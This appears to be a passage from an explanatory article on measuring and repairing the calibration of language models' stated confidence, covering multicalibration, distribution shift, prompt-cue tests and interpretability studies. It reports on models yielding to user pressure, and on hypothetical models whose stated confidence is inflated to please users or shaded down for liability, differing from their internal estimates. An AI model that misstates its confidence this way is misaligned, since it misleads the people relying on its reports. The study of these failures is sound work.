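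Li and colleagues had more success with a second model that looks at 20 of a user's questions, without the answers, and predicts how the first model's confidence should be adjusted for questions like those. They trained it on 20,000 artificial mixtures of questions, such as 80% algebra and 20% virology. For a traveller using model B, a correction of this kind could lower "80%" to 70% based on her first few questions. They deliberately biased the correction toward caution by penalising overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates in training, because they considered undeserved trust the worse mistake.

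### Finding regions that nobody has named

Subject labels reveal offsetting errors only if the errors vary by subject. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method doesn't need subject labels, and they applied it to real language models as well as artificial clusters.

The residual of an answer is its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus its confidence. An answer that model B gives at 80% has a residual of 0.2 if it is right and −0.8 if it is wrong. A single residual is almost no evidence about calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated answer at 80% must have one of these two values.

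The program therefore averages over similar questions. A learned map $\phi$ turns each question into a point, and the estimated error at a question $x$ is a weighted average of the residuals $r_i$ around it:

$$\hat{\delta}(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, r_i}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}, \qquad K(x, x_i) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The weight $K$ is close to 1 for nearby questions and close to 0 for distant ones, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A negative estimate means overconfidence. If the neighbourhood contains ten of B's everyday answers, seven of them right, and all count equally, the estimate is (7 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.8)/10 = −0.10. For ten medical answers with nine right, the estimate is +0.10. If the map mixes the two kinds in equal numbers, the estimate is zero and shows neither error.

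So the map has to separate the two kinds without information about which is which. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train it to maximize the average of $\hat{\delta}^2$. On model B, a map that separates the subjects scores 0.01 and a map that mixes them scores zero.

However, a map can score well without containing any information about regions if it puts every question far from all the others. Each estimate is then just one residual, and the average square is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which is 16 times the score of the correct map. The training therefore penalises points with too few neighbours. Large neighbourhoods are also needed to reduce noise. With ten everyday answers, chance typically moves the average by about 14 percentage points, more than B's actual error of ten. With 400 answers, chance moves it by only about two.

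The researchers choose the remaining settings, such as $\sigma$, on a separate set of questions. They correct each confidence by the estimated error and keep the settings that give the lowest Brier score. They then test the finished map on a third set, using only the original training questions as neighbours, so a test question's own outcome can't influence its estimate.

They ran this procedure on 12 models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families and on four datasets, for a total of 48 model-dataset pairings. Three of the datasets contain exam questions: MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and the medical set MedMCQA. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, a model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person preferred.

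For each pairing, they called a question's region overconfident if the estimated error was below −0.05 and underconfident if it was above 0.05. They then used a smoothed version of ECE to compare the calibration error in the worse region with the error on the whole test. The worse region's error was at least 0.06 higher in 18 of the 48 pairings. In those 18, the worse region contained 41% of the test questions on average.

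The other 30 pairings had smaller gaps, and some models were overconfident almost everywhere, which leaves little underconfidence to offset it. The errors varied most for Qwen-3 models on HH-RLHF and Llama models on MMLU. With Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF's division into "helpful" and "harmless" questions did not capture the pattern in the learned map. In several families, errors were more uneven in larger models than in smaller ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that models may improve faster in some areas than in others as they grow.

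Any search for bad regions will find some by chance. The researchers limited this problem by testing on held-out questions. They also repeated the analysis with shuffled outcomes and different random seeds, and they describe the regions as stable.

All 12 were base models, which haven't been through post-training, so raters hadn't rewarded them for sounding sure and developers hadn't trained them to add warnings. Commercial post-training therefore can't have caused these offsets. The researchers chose base models partly because earlier work found that post-training damages calibration, and partly because base models use a wider range of confidence levels.

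This makes it harder to infer commercial bias from a chatbot's errors. Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot is overconfident about travel and underconfident about medicine. Engagement and liability pressures might produce that pattern, but the base model may already have had it. To find out, she would need to compare the same model's errors by subject before and after post-training. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar didn't make that comparison. They also measured the probabilities models assign internally, so their results don't show how often stated confidence has the same hidden errors.

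### Hard questions and easy ones

Opposite errors can also come from the hard-easy effect that LifeEval showed in post-trained models, whose confidence changed less than their accuracy as questions got harder. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern across sets of questions. The models they tested were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where average accuracy was 58.6%, and on a task of spotting false answers. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where the models did much better, all but Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest, were underconfident.

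On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues also measured how fast each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty, defined as one minus the best achievable chance of being right. For a model that guesses about as well as possible, this slope would be 0 if confidence fell exactly as fast as accuracy, and 1 if confidence didn't change with difficulty. The slope averaged 0.168 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.732 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence was almost the same however hard the question was.

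Model B has a slope of exactly 1. Everyday questions are harder for it than medical and legal ones (70% right against 90%), and it states 80% confidence on both. An observer who saw only B's answers could explain this pattern as an extreme case of the hard-easy effect, without mentioning customers or lawsuits.

The psychologists explain this pattern statistically. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will tend to be too near the middle, so too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high. This explanation doesn't require a motive, but preferences for assured answers could still raise confidence at every level of difficulty, which would be consistent with the average overconfidence of nine points.

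*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports how far 12 models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on a standard set of tasks and a harder one. The gap was larger on the harder set for all 12. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for five of the models, with a minus sign for underconfidence.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 10.8 | 37.2 |
| Claude | −2.5 | 19.6 |
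| DeepSeek | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| Gemini | 10.2 | 34.0 |
| Llama | 25.2 | 49.2 |

Only the Claude model was underconfident on the standard tasks, and none of the 12 was underconfident on the hard ones. For the other 11, mixing the two sets can't make the average errors cancel, because both errors have the same sign. For Claude, average confidence would equal average accuracy on a test in which about 11% of the tasks were hard:

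$$0.89 \times (-2.5) + 0.11 \times 19.6 \approx 0$$

If half the tasks on a test were hard, the same model would be nearly nine points overconfident. A model's apparent calibration can therefore depend on how many hard questions the test includes. Even Claude's small gap on the standard tasks is an average of signed errors, so larger errors at different confidence levels may have cancelled out.

These results suggest that a full offset across difficulty is uncommon among current chatbots. Most are overconfident on ordinary tasks and more so on hard ones. Easy questions usually reduce the measured overconfidence without removing it, so the offset is partial.

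### Requiring calibration within every group

Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many groups, not only overall. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) as a protection against discrimination. They describe a lender that predicts the same low probability of repayment for everyone in a disadvantaged community. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated, but they harm the members who would be very likely to repay.

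To define multicalibration, the tester first chooses a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups. A model is multicalibrated for that collection, with tolerance $\alpha$, if for every group $S$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every stated confidence $v$,

$$\Big|\,v - \Pr\big(\text{right} \mid \text{question in } S,\ \text{confidence} = v\big)\Big| \le \alpha$$

The full definition makes an exception for confidence levels that very few members of a group share.

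If the only group is the whole test, model B passes with a tolerance of zero. If the collection also includes everyday questions, the left-hand side is |0.80 − 0.70| = 0.10, so B fails at any tolerance below 0.10. Model A passes in both cases. But if the groups are questions asked in the morning and in the afternoon, each with the same even mix of subjects, B passes again. A claim that a model is multicalibrated therefore means little without the list of groups.

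The groups can overlap, and sometimes they must. Suppose another model states 80% on every answer and gets the following shares right, with equal numbers of questions in each cell:

| | Everyday | Medical and legal |
|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 90% |
| French | 90% | 70% |

This model is calibrated on everyday questions, on medical and legal questions, and on questions in English and in French. Its confidence is still ten points too high or too low on every question. A tester would find these errors only by checking combinations of subject and language, such as medical questions in French.

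She can't demand calibration on every conceivable group, because after seeing the results she could group all the wrong answers together, and no honest forecaster would be calibrated on that group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore consider only groups that can be identified from the questions themselves, using a chosen kind of computation such as a small decision tree. They prove that a multicalibrated predictor always exists for a collection of such groups if the groups are large enough, and that it need not be much more complex than the rules that define the groups. They also show how to turn any predictor into a multicalibrated one without making it less accurate.

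Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, study the standard method for that repair, which repeatedly searches for a group with a systematic error and adjusts the predictions for that group. In their simulations, dividing limited data into more groups improved calibration but sometimes slightly increased the overall prediction error. The repair can overfit when many of its groups contain only a few cases.

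Ye and Li also simulated a repair program without data on which demographic group each case belonged to. The program barely reduced the errors within those groups, even with a flexible method. By analogy, a developer repairing model B would need information that distinguishes everyday questions from medical ones. A question's wording usually provides this, but it may not show whether the person asking is a child or a doctor.

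Multicalibration is hard to measure on a finite test because accuracy in small groups varies by chance. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at 80%, and a tester checks 100 separate groups of 25 answers. Chance moves each group's accuracy by about eight points, and the worst of the 100 will typically look more than 20 points wrong. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) divides each group's error by the noise expected in a group of that size before looking for the worst one. If confidence levels are similar throughout, an error in a group of 25 counts a tenth as much as the same error in a full test of 2,500.

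That is a sensible protection against false alarms, but it also means a test can give little weight to a real error in a small but important group, such as questions about children's medicines. A developer who cares about that group has to collect more answers, since no choice of statistic can replace them.

### When the mix of questions changes

Multicalibration also protects against some kinds of distribution shift. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) studies problems such as using records from one hospital to learn about patients elsewhere. The traditional method reweights the original records to resemble the new population. If elderly patients are twice as common in the new hospital, each elderly patient's record counts double. This requires a new calculation for every hospital.

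Their alternative is to build one predictor from the original data and average its predictions over each new population. They call a predictor universally adaptable if, for any new population $t$,

$$\text{error}_t(\text{average prediction}) \le \text{error}_t(\text{best reweighted estimate}) + \beta$$

Here the error is the distance from the true average outcome in the new population, "best" means the best in a chosen class of reweighting rules, and $\beta$ is a small allowance. Kim and colleagues prove that multicalibration guarantees this if its groups are rich enough to represent those rules. If a chatbot met this condition, a hospital could estimate what share of the chatbot's answers to its questions are right by averaging their stated confidence, without checking any of them.

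The reason is easiest to see when the groups describe the change exactly. Let $X$ be a question, $Y$ the outcome (1 for a right answer) and $f(X)$ the stated confidence. Let $w(X)$ be how many times more common a question is in later use than in the test. If the chance of a right answer to each question stays the same, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{later}}\big[Y - f(X)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[w(X)\,(Y - f(X))\big]$$

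The right-hand side is a weighted error on the original test. Multicalibration can cover weights as well as groups, because a group is a weight of 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. If the model has no error under the weights $w$, it will have no average error in later use.

In the earlier example, everyday questions rose from 50% to 80% of the mix. Their weight is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the weight of medical and legal questions is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. For model B, the weighted error is

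$$0.5 \times 1.6 \times (-0.10) + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.10 = -0.06$$

This is B's six points of overconfidence on the new mix, calculated entirely from the old test. For model A, both local errors are zero, so the sum is zero however the two subjects are weighted. Calibration on the whole test shows only that the sum is zero when the subjects have equal weight. As Guy and colleagues point out, this doesn't guarantee good performance when the examples are weighted differently.

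The form of multicalibration in Kim and colleagues' main result is a weak one, often called multiaccuracy. It requires the errors in each group to average zero over all confidence levels together, so the guarantee covers only average accuracy in the new population. A model could satisfy it while being too confident at 90% and too hesitant at 60%. The stronger form requires the weighted error to be zero at each stated confidence $v$:

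$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[w(X)\,(Y - f(X)) \mid f(X) = v\big] = 0$$

With this condition, the model stays calibrated at every level after the change, so its reliability diagram would still lie on the diagonal.

The guarantee depends on the groups matching the change. *HappyMap* (2023), which extends the result to other kinds of prediction, describes the ideal case, in which the chosen class already contains the weights for the unseen population. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on all everyday questions, and is right on 80% of those about trains and 60% of those about recipes. With equal numbers of each, it is calibrated on everyday questions as a group. If recipe questions replace the train questions, everyday questions keep the same share of the total, but the model becomes ten points overconfident on them. A tester who had only the groups "everyday" and "medical and legal" would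 have had no warning.

Ye and Li extend the theorem to groups that match the change only approximately. If $\tilde{w}$ is a set of weights that the test did cover, the average error in later use is at most

$$\text{Err}(\tilde{w}) + C\,\lVert w - \tilde{w} \rVert + \alpha$$

where $\text{Err}(\tilde{w})$ is the error of a traditional estimate that uses the weights $\tilde{w}$, and $C$ is a constant that limits how large the errors can be. If $\tilde{w}$ equals $w$, only the tolerance $\alpha$ remains. The further apart they are, the weaker the guarantee becomes. Ye and Li also show that staying calibrated within groups after a change requires more than staying calibrated overall. For a chatbot to remain calibrated for French speakers when medical questions become more common, the original test must have covered medical questions in French.

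The test must have included every kind of question that comes up in later use. If it had no questions about tax, reweighting its results cannot show how the model performs on tax.

### When the correct answers change

All of these guarantees assume that the chance of a right answer to a given question stays the same. A new train timetable breaks that assumption, because answers that used to be right are now wrong, even if people ask the same questions.

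Grouping questions more finely can't solve this. In the earlier example where everyday accuracy fell from 70% to 60%, model A had been calibrated on every group of questions in the original test but still became ten points overconfident on everyday questions. Nothing in that test distinguished questions whose answers would soon go out of date from the rest.

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* deals with this by letting the weights depend on the outcome as well as the question. Suppose a chatbot gets equal numbers of weekday and weekend questions about trains in each season. In summer, engineers close lines at weekends, and the chatbot is right on 95% of weekday questions and 85% of weekend ones. In winter, the engineers work on weekdays instead, and the two figures swap. The chatbot is therefore right 90% of the time in both seasons.

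A developer who tests only in summer might train the chatbot to state 95% on weekdays and 85% at weekends. The chatbot would then be calibrated on both, and would stay calibrated if more people travelled at weekends. But in winter it would be ten points too high on weekdays and ten too low at weekends. If it had stated 90% every time, it would have been calibrated overall in both seasons.

To find this out, the developer needs answers from both seasons. She pools them and weights each combination of question and outcome by how much more common it is in one season than in the pool:

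$$h(x, y) = \frac{p_{\text{season}}(x, y)}{p_{\text{pool}}(x, y)}$$

For winter weekdays, 85% of answers are right, compared with 90% in the pool, so a right answer gets a weight of 85/90 ≈ 0.94 and a wrong one gets 15/10 = 1.5. With these weights, the pooled data behave like winter data, and the error in the 95% forecasts shows. The forecast of 90% passes with either season's weights.

The paper proves that passing such tests is equivalent to invariance, apart from technical conditions and small differences in tolerance. A forecast is invariant if it uses only information that has the same relation to the outcome in every environment. The environments in this example are the seasons, and the day of the week relates differently to accuracy in each, so an invariant forecast can't use it.

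The guarantee is weaker than the one for a change in the mix alone. Under it, relabelling the forecasts, for instance by reading every 90% as 85%, can't improve them much, but they may not be the best possible forecasts in each environment. With a tolerance of $\alpha$, relabelling can lower the Brier score by at most $2\sqrt{\alpha}$. The paper measures $\alpha$ in squared units, so an error of one percentage point corresponds to $\alpha$ = 0.0001 and a limit of 0.02. That is twice the difference in Brier score between models A and B, so the formula alone may not rule out an error that matters.

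Invariance can also require a forecaster to give up useful information. In summer, stating 90% every time gives a Brier score 0.05² = 0.0025 worse than using the day of the week. Invariance can also be impossible to achieve. If a tester includes the outcome among the weights, a model can pass only by knowing every answer's outcome in advance.

Most importantly, the test has to include the kinds of change that will occur later, or combinations of them. A developer with data from summer and winter can check for seasonal changes. But if a rail company then replaces its whole timetable, the later data may not resemble either season's.

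### An offset within each answer

Model C passes every test in this section that model A passes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a predictor that outputs the true probabilities is multicalibrated for every collection of groups. C outputs the true probabilities in the invented example, so universal adaptability holds for C too.

Group tests can still detect a version of C in which the two pressures don't cancel on every subject. Suppose they are equal on most subjects, but liability pressure is five points stronger on children's medicines. The model's confidence there would be five points too low, and a tester with enough answers on that subject would find the error. Two separate pressures are unlikely to match everywhere by accident, so a model that passes on many varied groups is less likely to depend on an uneven balance between them, though it could still depend on an even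 one.

The theorems about change don't help with an even balance, because they allow for new questions, and in some cases new correct answers, but keep the model $f$ fixed. An incentive change replaces $f$ with another function at the next round of training and leaves the questions and correct answers unchanged. If C's liability pull weakened, a tester who repeated her group tests on the new version would find the same error in every group, but she could not have predicted this from her earlier results.

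## Testing whether a single answer's confidence follows the evidence

Model C's two pressures cancel on every answer, so comparing its answers with the outcomes can't distinguish it from model A. A tester has to change the prompt, or the model's internal calculations if she has access to them, and see whether the stated confidence moves.

### Changing the prompt

Suppose a traveller asks which platform her train leaves from, and the models' answers to questions like this are right 70% of the time. The tester repeats the question with an extra sentence that contains no information about trains. In one version it is "Please just give me a definite answer", a cue about what the user wants to hear. In another it is "My employer will sue if this is wrong", a cue about legal exposure. A third version has evidence instead, such as a notice from the station, and with it the answers are right 85%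 of the time.

Confidence that follows the evidence should stay at 70% whichever cue she adds and rise to 85% with the notice. The table shows the confidence each model would state if a cue strengthened the matching pressure on B and C by six points. It includes a version of C in which training fixed each pressure at ten points, regardless of the prompt.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C, pressures respond to cues | Model C, pressures fixed |
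|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 70% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| User wants a definite answer | 70% | 86% | 76% | 70% |
| User mentions a lawsuit | 70% | 74% | 64% | 70% |
| Both cues | 70% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Station notice added, no cues | 85% | 95% | 85% | 85% |

Adding evidence separates B from a base-rate forecaster, which would give 80% in every row, but it doesn't separate A from C. Varying the cues separates A from C only if the prompt affects C's pressures. A shift in confidence is therefore evidence against tracking, but the absence of a shift doesn't establish tracking. The tester also has to vary the cues one at a time, because a prompt that strengthens both pressures equally leaves C at 70%.

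The cue must not contain evidence. "I think it's platform 5" puts pressure on the model, but users are sometimes right. If the station has only two platforms, the model is 70% sure of platform 4, and users who say this are right 60% of the time, the correct confidence in platform 4 is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61$$

A drop of nine points is therefore reasonable, and only a larger one would suggest deference.

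Rewording alone can also move the figures. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited small open models with several wordings of the same prompts. On a hard exam, asking for a percentage instead of a decimal shifted the measured overconfidence by less than ten points in four of their five main models and by at least ten in the fifth. With one paraphrase, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence on fewer than 5% of the examples in three of the five datasets. A six-point response to a lawsuit cue could easily be an effect of wording. If shifts on single questions typically vary by 20 points, using 100 questions reduces the uncertainty in the average shift to about two points, but it doesn't show whether the legal content or just the extra sentence caused the shift. To separate the two, the tester needs to compare the cue with several irrelevant sentences of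 similar length.

### Studies of user pressure

Most studies of user pressure measure whether a model changes its answer, not its confidence. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared five forms of pressure on models that handle both images and text. A bare assertion of the wrong answer affected the models' reasoning more than an appeal to authority or to what other people think. The rate at which a bare assertion swayed the reasoning ranged from 31% for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview to 79% for GPT-5.4-Mini. Because the forms that sound most forceful weren't the most effective, a tester who tries only one strongly worded cue could easily miss a model's weakness.

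A 2024 study by Sicilia and colleagues deals more directly with confidence. According to *PARROT* (2025), it measured how a user's suggestions change a model's calibration, and found that going along with the user can sometimes make calibration look better. This could happen if a model states 90% confidence when it is right 70% of the time, and a doubtful user talks it down to 70%. She improves its calibration even if she knows nothing about the subject, because her influence offsets the model's overconfidence.

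Other studies vary who is speaking. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence figure improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining. Xu, Wen and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer as an expert or a layman, or as people of different races, genders and ages. The models' confidence followed stereotypes. Part of the difference between expert and layman might be accurate role-play, since a layman should be less sure, but a person's race is no reason to be more or less sure.

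In a conversation, a model may also grow more or less confident as it rereads its own replies. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) isolates this effect with follow-up questions that ask for more detail without agreeing or disagreeing. A test of user pressure over several turns needs a control that uses the same kind of questions.

None of these studies varies legal exposure. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes tests that vary implied reward and punishment, along with the user's confidence and status. The implied punishment could include a lawsuit, but the paper reports no results from these tests.

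Some prompts in Miao and Ungar (2026), *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, come close to a liability cue. To get a wide range of stated confidence, they added various notes to a question about how sure the model was. In a pilot study on Qwen2.5-7B, they estimated that stated confidence would be 95–100% with no note, and 40–60% with a note telling the model that it was "making important decisions", that it should avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence, and that it should try to be honest. Confidence fell sharply with no new evidence about the problem, but the note tells the model directly how to report confidence as well as raising the stakes, and it doesn't mention the law.

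### Two opposing biases on one answer

Tests that vary the evidence can be very simple. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) uses stories about a pencil in a red, white or blue box. The pencil is certainly in the blue box if the story rules out red and white, but only might be if the story rules out white alone. The small model Qwen3-4B was overconfident in its choice of words, in how rarely it declined to answer, and in its numerical scores. The stories make clear what the evidence supports, so the tester doesn't need to estimate it from hundreds of outcomes.

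*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) varied both evidence and an irrelevant cue. The researchers asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again. The irrelevant cue was whether the second prompt displayed or hid the model's original choice. The evidence was advice from another language model with a stated accuracy, such as 70%. The researchers had invented this other model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

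Seeing its own earlier choice gives the model no new information about the city. The advice does, and Bayes' rule says how much it should matter. If the model is 80% sure and a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

In the main experiment, when its original choice was hidden, Gemma 3 12B responded to contrary advice an average of 2.58 times as strongly as Bayes' rule allows. In this example, that would lower its confidence to about 37%, low enough for the model to switch answers. It gave agreeing advice almost exactly the right weight. The table shows how far the model's confidence in its original choice was above or below the Bayesian figure.

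| Advice | Original choice hidden | Original choice shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 points too high | 21.0 points too high |
| Disagrees | 30.0 points too low | 8.6 points too high |

When both biases act on the same answer, they largely offset each other. This is the closest result to model C in these experiments, although neither bias has an obvious commercial source. The researchers could identify the two biases only because they had measured each one separately; from the 8.6 points alone, they would have concluded that the model was mildly overconfident.

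The biases don't add up as they do in model C. Their sum would make confidence nine points too low, but measured confidence was 8.6 points too high. So a developer who knew the exact size of each bias might still mispredict their combined effect. Because 8.6 is a signed average, the errors on individual questions could also be larger. The researchers took confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its two options, so the results might differ for a percentage the model states in words.

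### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Researchers can examine the internals of an open model. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers called activations. A direction is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. A linear probe is a formula fitted to find the direction that best predicts something, such as whether the model will answer correctly.

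Miao and Ungar studied open models with seven or eight billion parameters from the Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They measured how often a model solved each question in 50 attempts, then trained a probe to predict that rate from the model's activations when they prompted it only for an answer. They trained another probe to predict stated confidence, this time prompting the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem. The first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the second up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

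The cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04 at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the model for which the paper plots the result. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity below 0.04, so these two are about as unrelated as a random pair.

That alone doesn't prove that stated confidence ignores accuracy. North and east are at right angles, but along a road that runs north-east, a town further north is also further east. In the same way, readings along two directions $u$ and $v$ can be correlated even if the directions are perpendicular:

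$$\text{Cov}(u^\top h,\; v^\top h) = u^\top \Sigma\, v$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance across questions. The correlation is zero for every pair of perpendicular directions only if the activations vary equally in all directions.

Miao and Ungar's additional checks largely answer this objection. When they tried to predict stated confidence from the ten directions linked to accuracy, or accuracy from those linked to confidence, they recovered less than 9% of what the proper probe explained. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its predictive power. Removing the confidence directions had a larger effect, reducing the accuracy probe's predictive power by 4–28%, depending on the layer.

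They then changed the activations, a technique called steering. They found the average difference between activations for high and low stated confidence, and added or subtracted it while the model was stating its confidence. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence was 45% without steering, 18% when they subtracted the difference at a strength of 0.75, and 86% when they added it at the same strength. Some effects were much smaller. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the same treatment moved Qwen2.5-7B's average confidence only between 53% and 64%.

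Steering shows that this pattern influences the stated confidence, but it would presumably work on model A too, so it doesn't show that the stated confidence had stopped following the evidence. The researchers found better evidence of a gap when they used the accuracy probe to choose a suitable confidence for each question and steered the model to state it. On the mathematics problems, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The models therefore contained usable information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence didn't reflect.

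In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. The chance that a random right answer had a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one was 0.55, barely better than guessing, while a probe of the model's activations scored 0.81. Training the model on its own success rates raised the score for stated confidence to 0.77, but only after a planned version of the experiment had failed. In the successful version, the model stated either 5% or 95% almost every time, and its answers became less accurate.

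Miao and Ungar also report that asking a model to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same response reverses the relation between the two signals. The cosine similarity, this time between average differences, was +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it did both. They attribute this to reasoning that interferes with the rating. However, the rating comes before the solution in their combined prompt, and they say they used activations from the end of the prompt throughout. The model hadn't written any reasoning by then, so the request to solve the problem must have been enough to cause the reversal.

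### When a model works out its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, a different team led by Kumaran (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigated when a model arrives at the confidence it states. The model might work out a figure only when someone asks for it, or it might assess its answer as soon as it finishes and retrieve that assessment later. The team worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and repeated the main tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

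They focused on the line break just after the answer. A model's activations at any point depend only on the text up to that point, so at the line break the model hasn't yet read the request for a confidence rating. Yet steering the activations there changed the confidence it later stated. Steering them one position later had no effect. They also took the line-break activations from a question where the model had low confidence and inserted them into one where it had high confidence. Its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed.

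In another test, the researchers prevented the model from looking back at the question and answer when it stated its confidence. This changed about 10% of the confidence figures, no more than a control did. Preventing it from looking back at the line break instead changed about 21%. The model seems to store an assessment after answering and read it later, although the modest percentages mean it may also arrive at its confidence in other ways.

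The pressures in model C could act before or after the model stores its assessment. If liability pressure acts only afterward, a tester could detect the offset by comparing the stored assessment with the stated figure. If both pressures act earlier, the assessment will already correspond to 70% and the comparison will show no difference.

Kumaran and colleagues describe the assessment as a sophisticated evaluation of the answer. The probabilities Gemma gave to the words of its answer explained only 10% of the variation in its stated confidence, while the stored activations explained 38%. But these percentages measure how well the stated confidence can be predicted, whether or not it is justified. The activations would also predict a habit of sounding sure on certain topics. Gemma's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance, which is better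 evidence that it partly follows accuracy.

That makes Gemma look more self-aware than Miao and Ungar's models. The difference may come from Gemma's size or from the prompt, since it rated an answer it had already given, while the other models rated their chances of success before trying.

The 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues also gives a reason for caution about probes, which could decode both correctness and confidence from positions where steering had no effect. A probe can therefore find information that the model never uses, so a good estimate of accuracy in a model's activations doesn't mean that the model formed that estimate and then overstated it.

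### Components that inflate confidence on wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its confidence when it is wrong. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one, kept the rest of the conversation the same, and remeasured the model's preference for high or low ratings. For the main analysis, they kept the cases in which confidence fell sharply after the replacement, meaning the model had been more confident in the wrong answer than in the correct one.

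Zhao and colleagues then found that fewer than 1% of the connections inside the model carried most of the difference. Disabling those connections removed 74–79% of the preference for high ratings. The important components were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions. The researchers conclude that these components respond to the answer the model has committed to, whether or not it is correct.

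A model that is more confident in a wrong answer than in the right one may still be following its evidence. Someone who misremembers that a train leaves from platform 5 will be less confident when told to say platform 4, the correct platform. So the replacement test alone doesn't distinguish inflated confidence from a sincere error. The finding that similar components operate across different kinds of question is better evidence that something raises the model's confidence in general.

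Weakening ten of these components improved calibration on all the questions, including those the model had answered correctly. On one set of factual questions, steering reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111. For Llama, replacing the components' activity with a fixed average reduced ECE from 0.570 to 0.018, while moderate steering reduced it only to 0.063. But steering gave the better Brier score (0.146, against 0.161 for the replacement). Llama's answers were the same in both cases, so its confidence must have been worse at separating right answers from wrong ones after the replacement than after steering. The replacement thus moved Llama toward model B. On an exam covering many subjects, it reduced Llama's ECE by only 3%.

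Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, took a similar approach to attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of the text. They identified heads that support confident wrong answers and heads that contribute nothing to confident right ones, then switched off some of them, typically six to eight. They report better calibration with little loss of accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using three models with seven to nine billion parameters. They measured confidence as the probability a model gives to its chosen option, so the same heads may not affect the confidence it states.

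Neither study traces the inflated confidence to a commercial reward. Zhao and colleagues suggest that post-training might strengthen it, and propose comparing a model's components at successive stages of training, but they tested only post-trained models. Miao and Ungar found that steering patterns taken from models before post-training also worked on the post-trained versions, where they lowered Llama's average confidence from 88% to 11%. So at least part of the mechanism that sets stated confidence existed before anyone trained the model to please users.

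### Finding both pressures inside model C

A gap between a model's internal estimate and its stated confidence suggests that the stated figure doesn't follow the evidence. Model C might have no such gap, so a tester would have to find the upward and downward pressures on its confidence and remove them one at a time. On an everyday question, removing only the upward pressure would lower C's confidence from 70% to 60%, and removing only the downward pressure would raise it from 70% to 80%. Model A would stay at 70% because it has neither pressure.

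Zhao and colleagues' method finds components that raise a model's confidence. Finding components that lower it would require the opposite kind of example, such as correct answers in which the model has too little confidence. The earlier tests of author identification suggest that some models would give many such answers.

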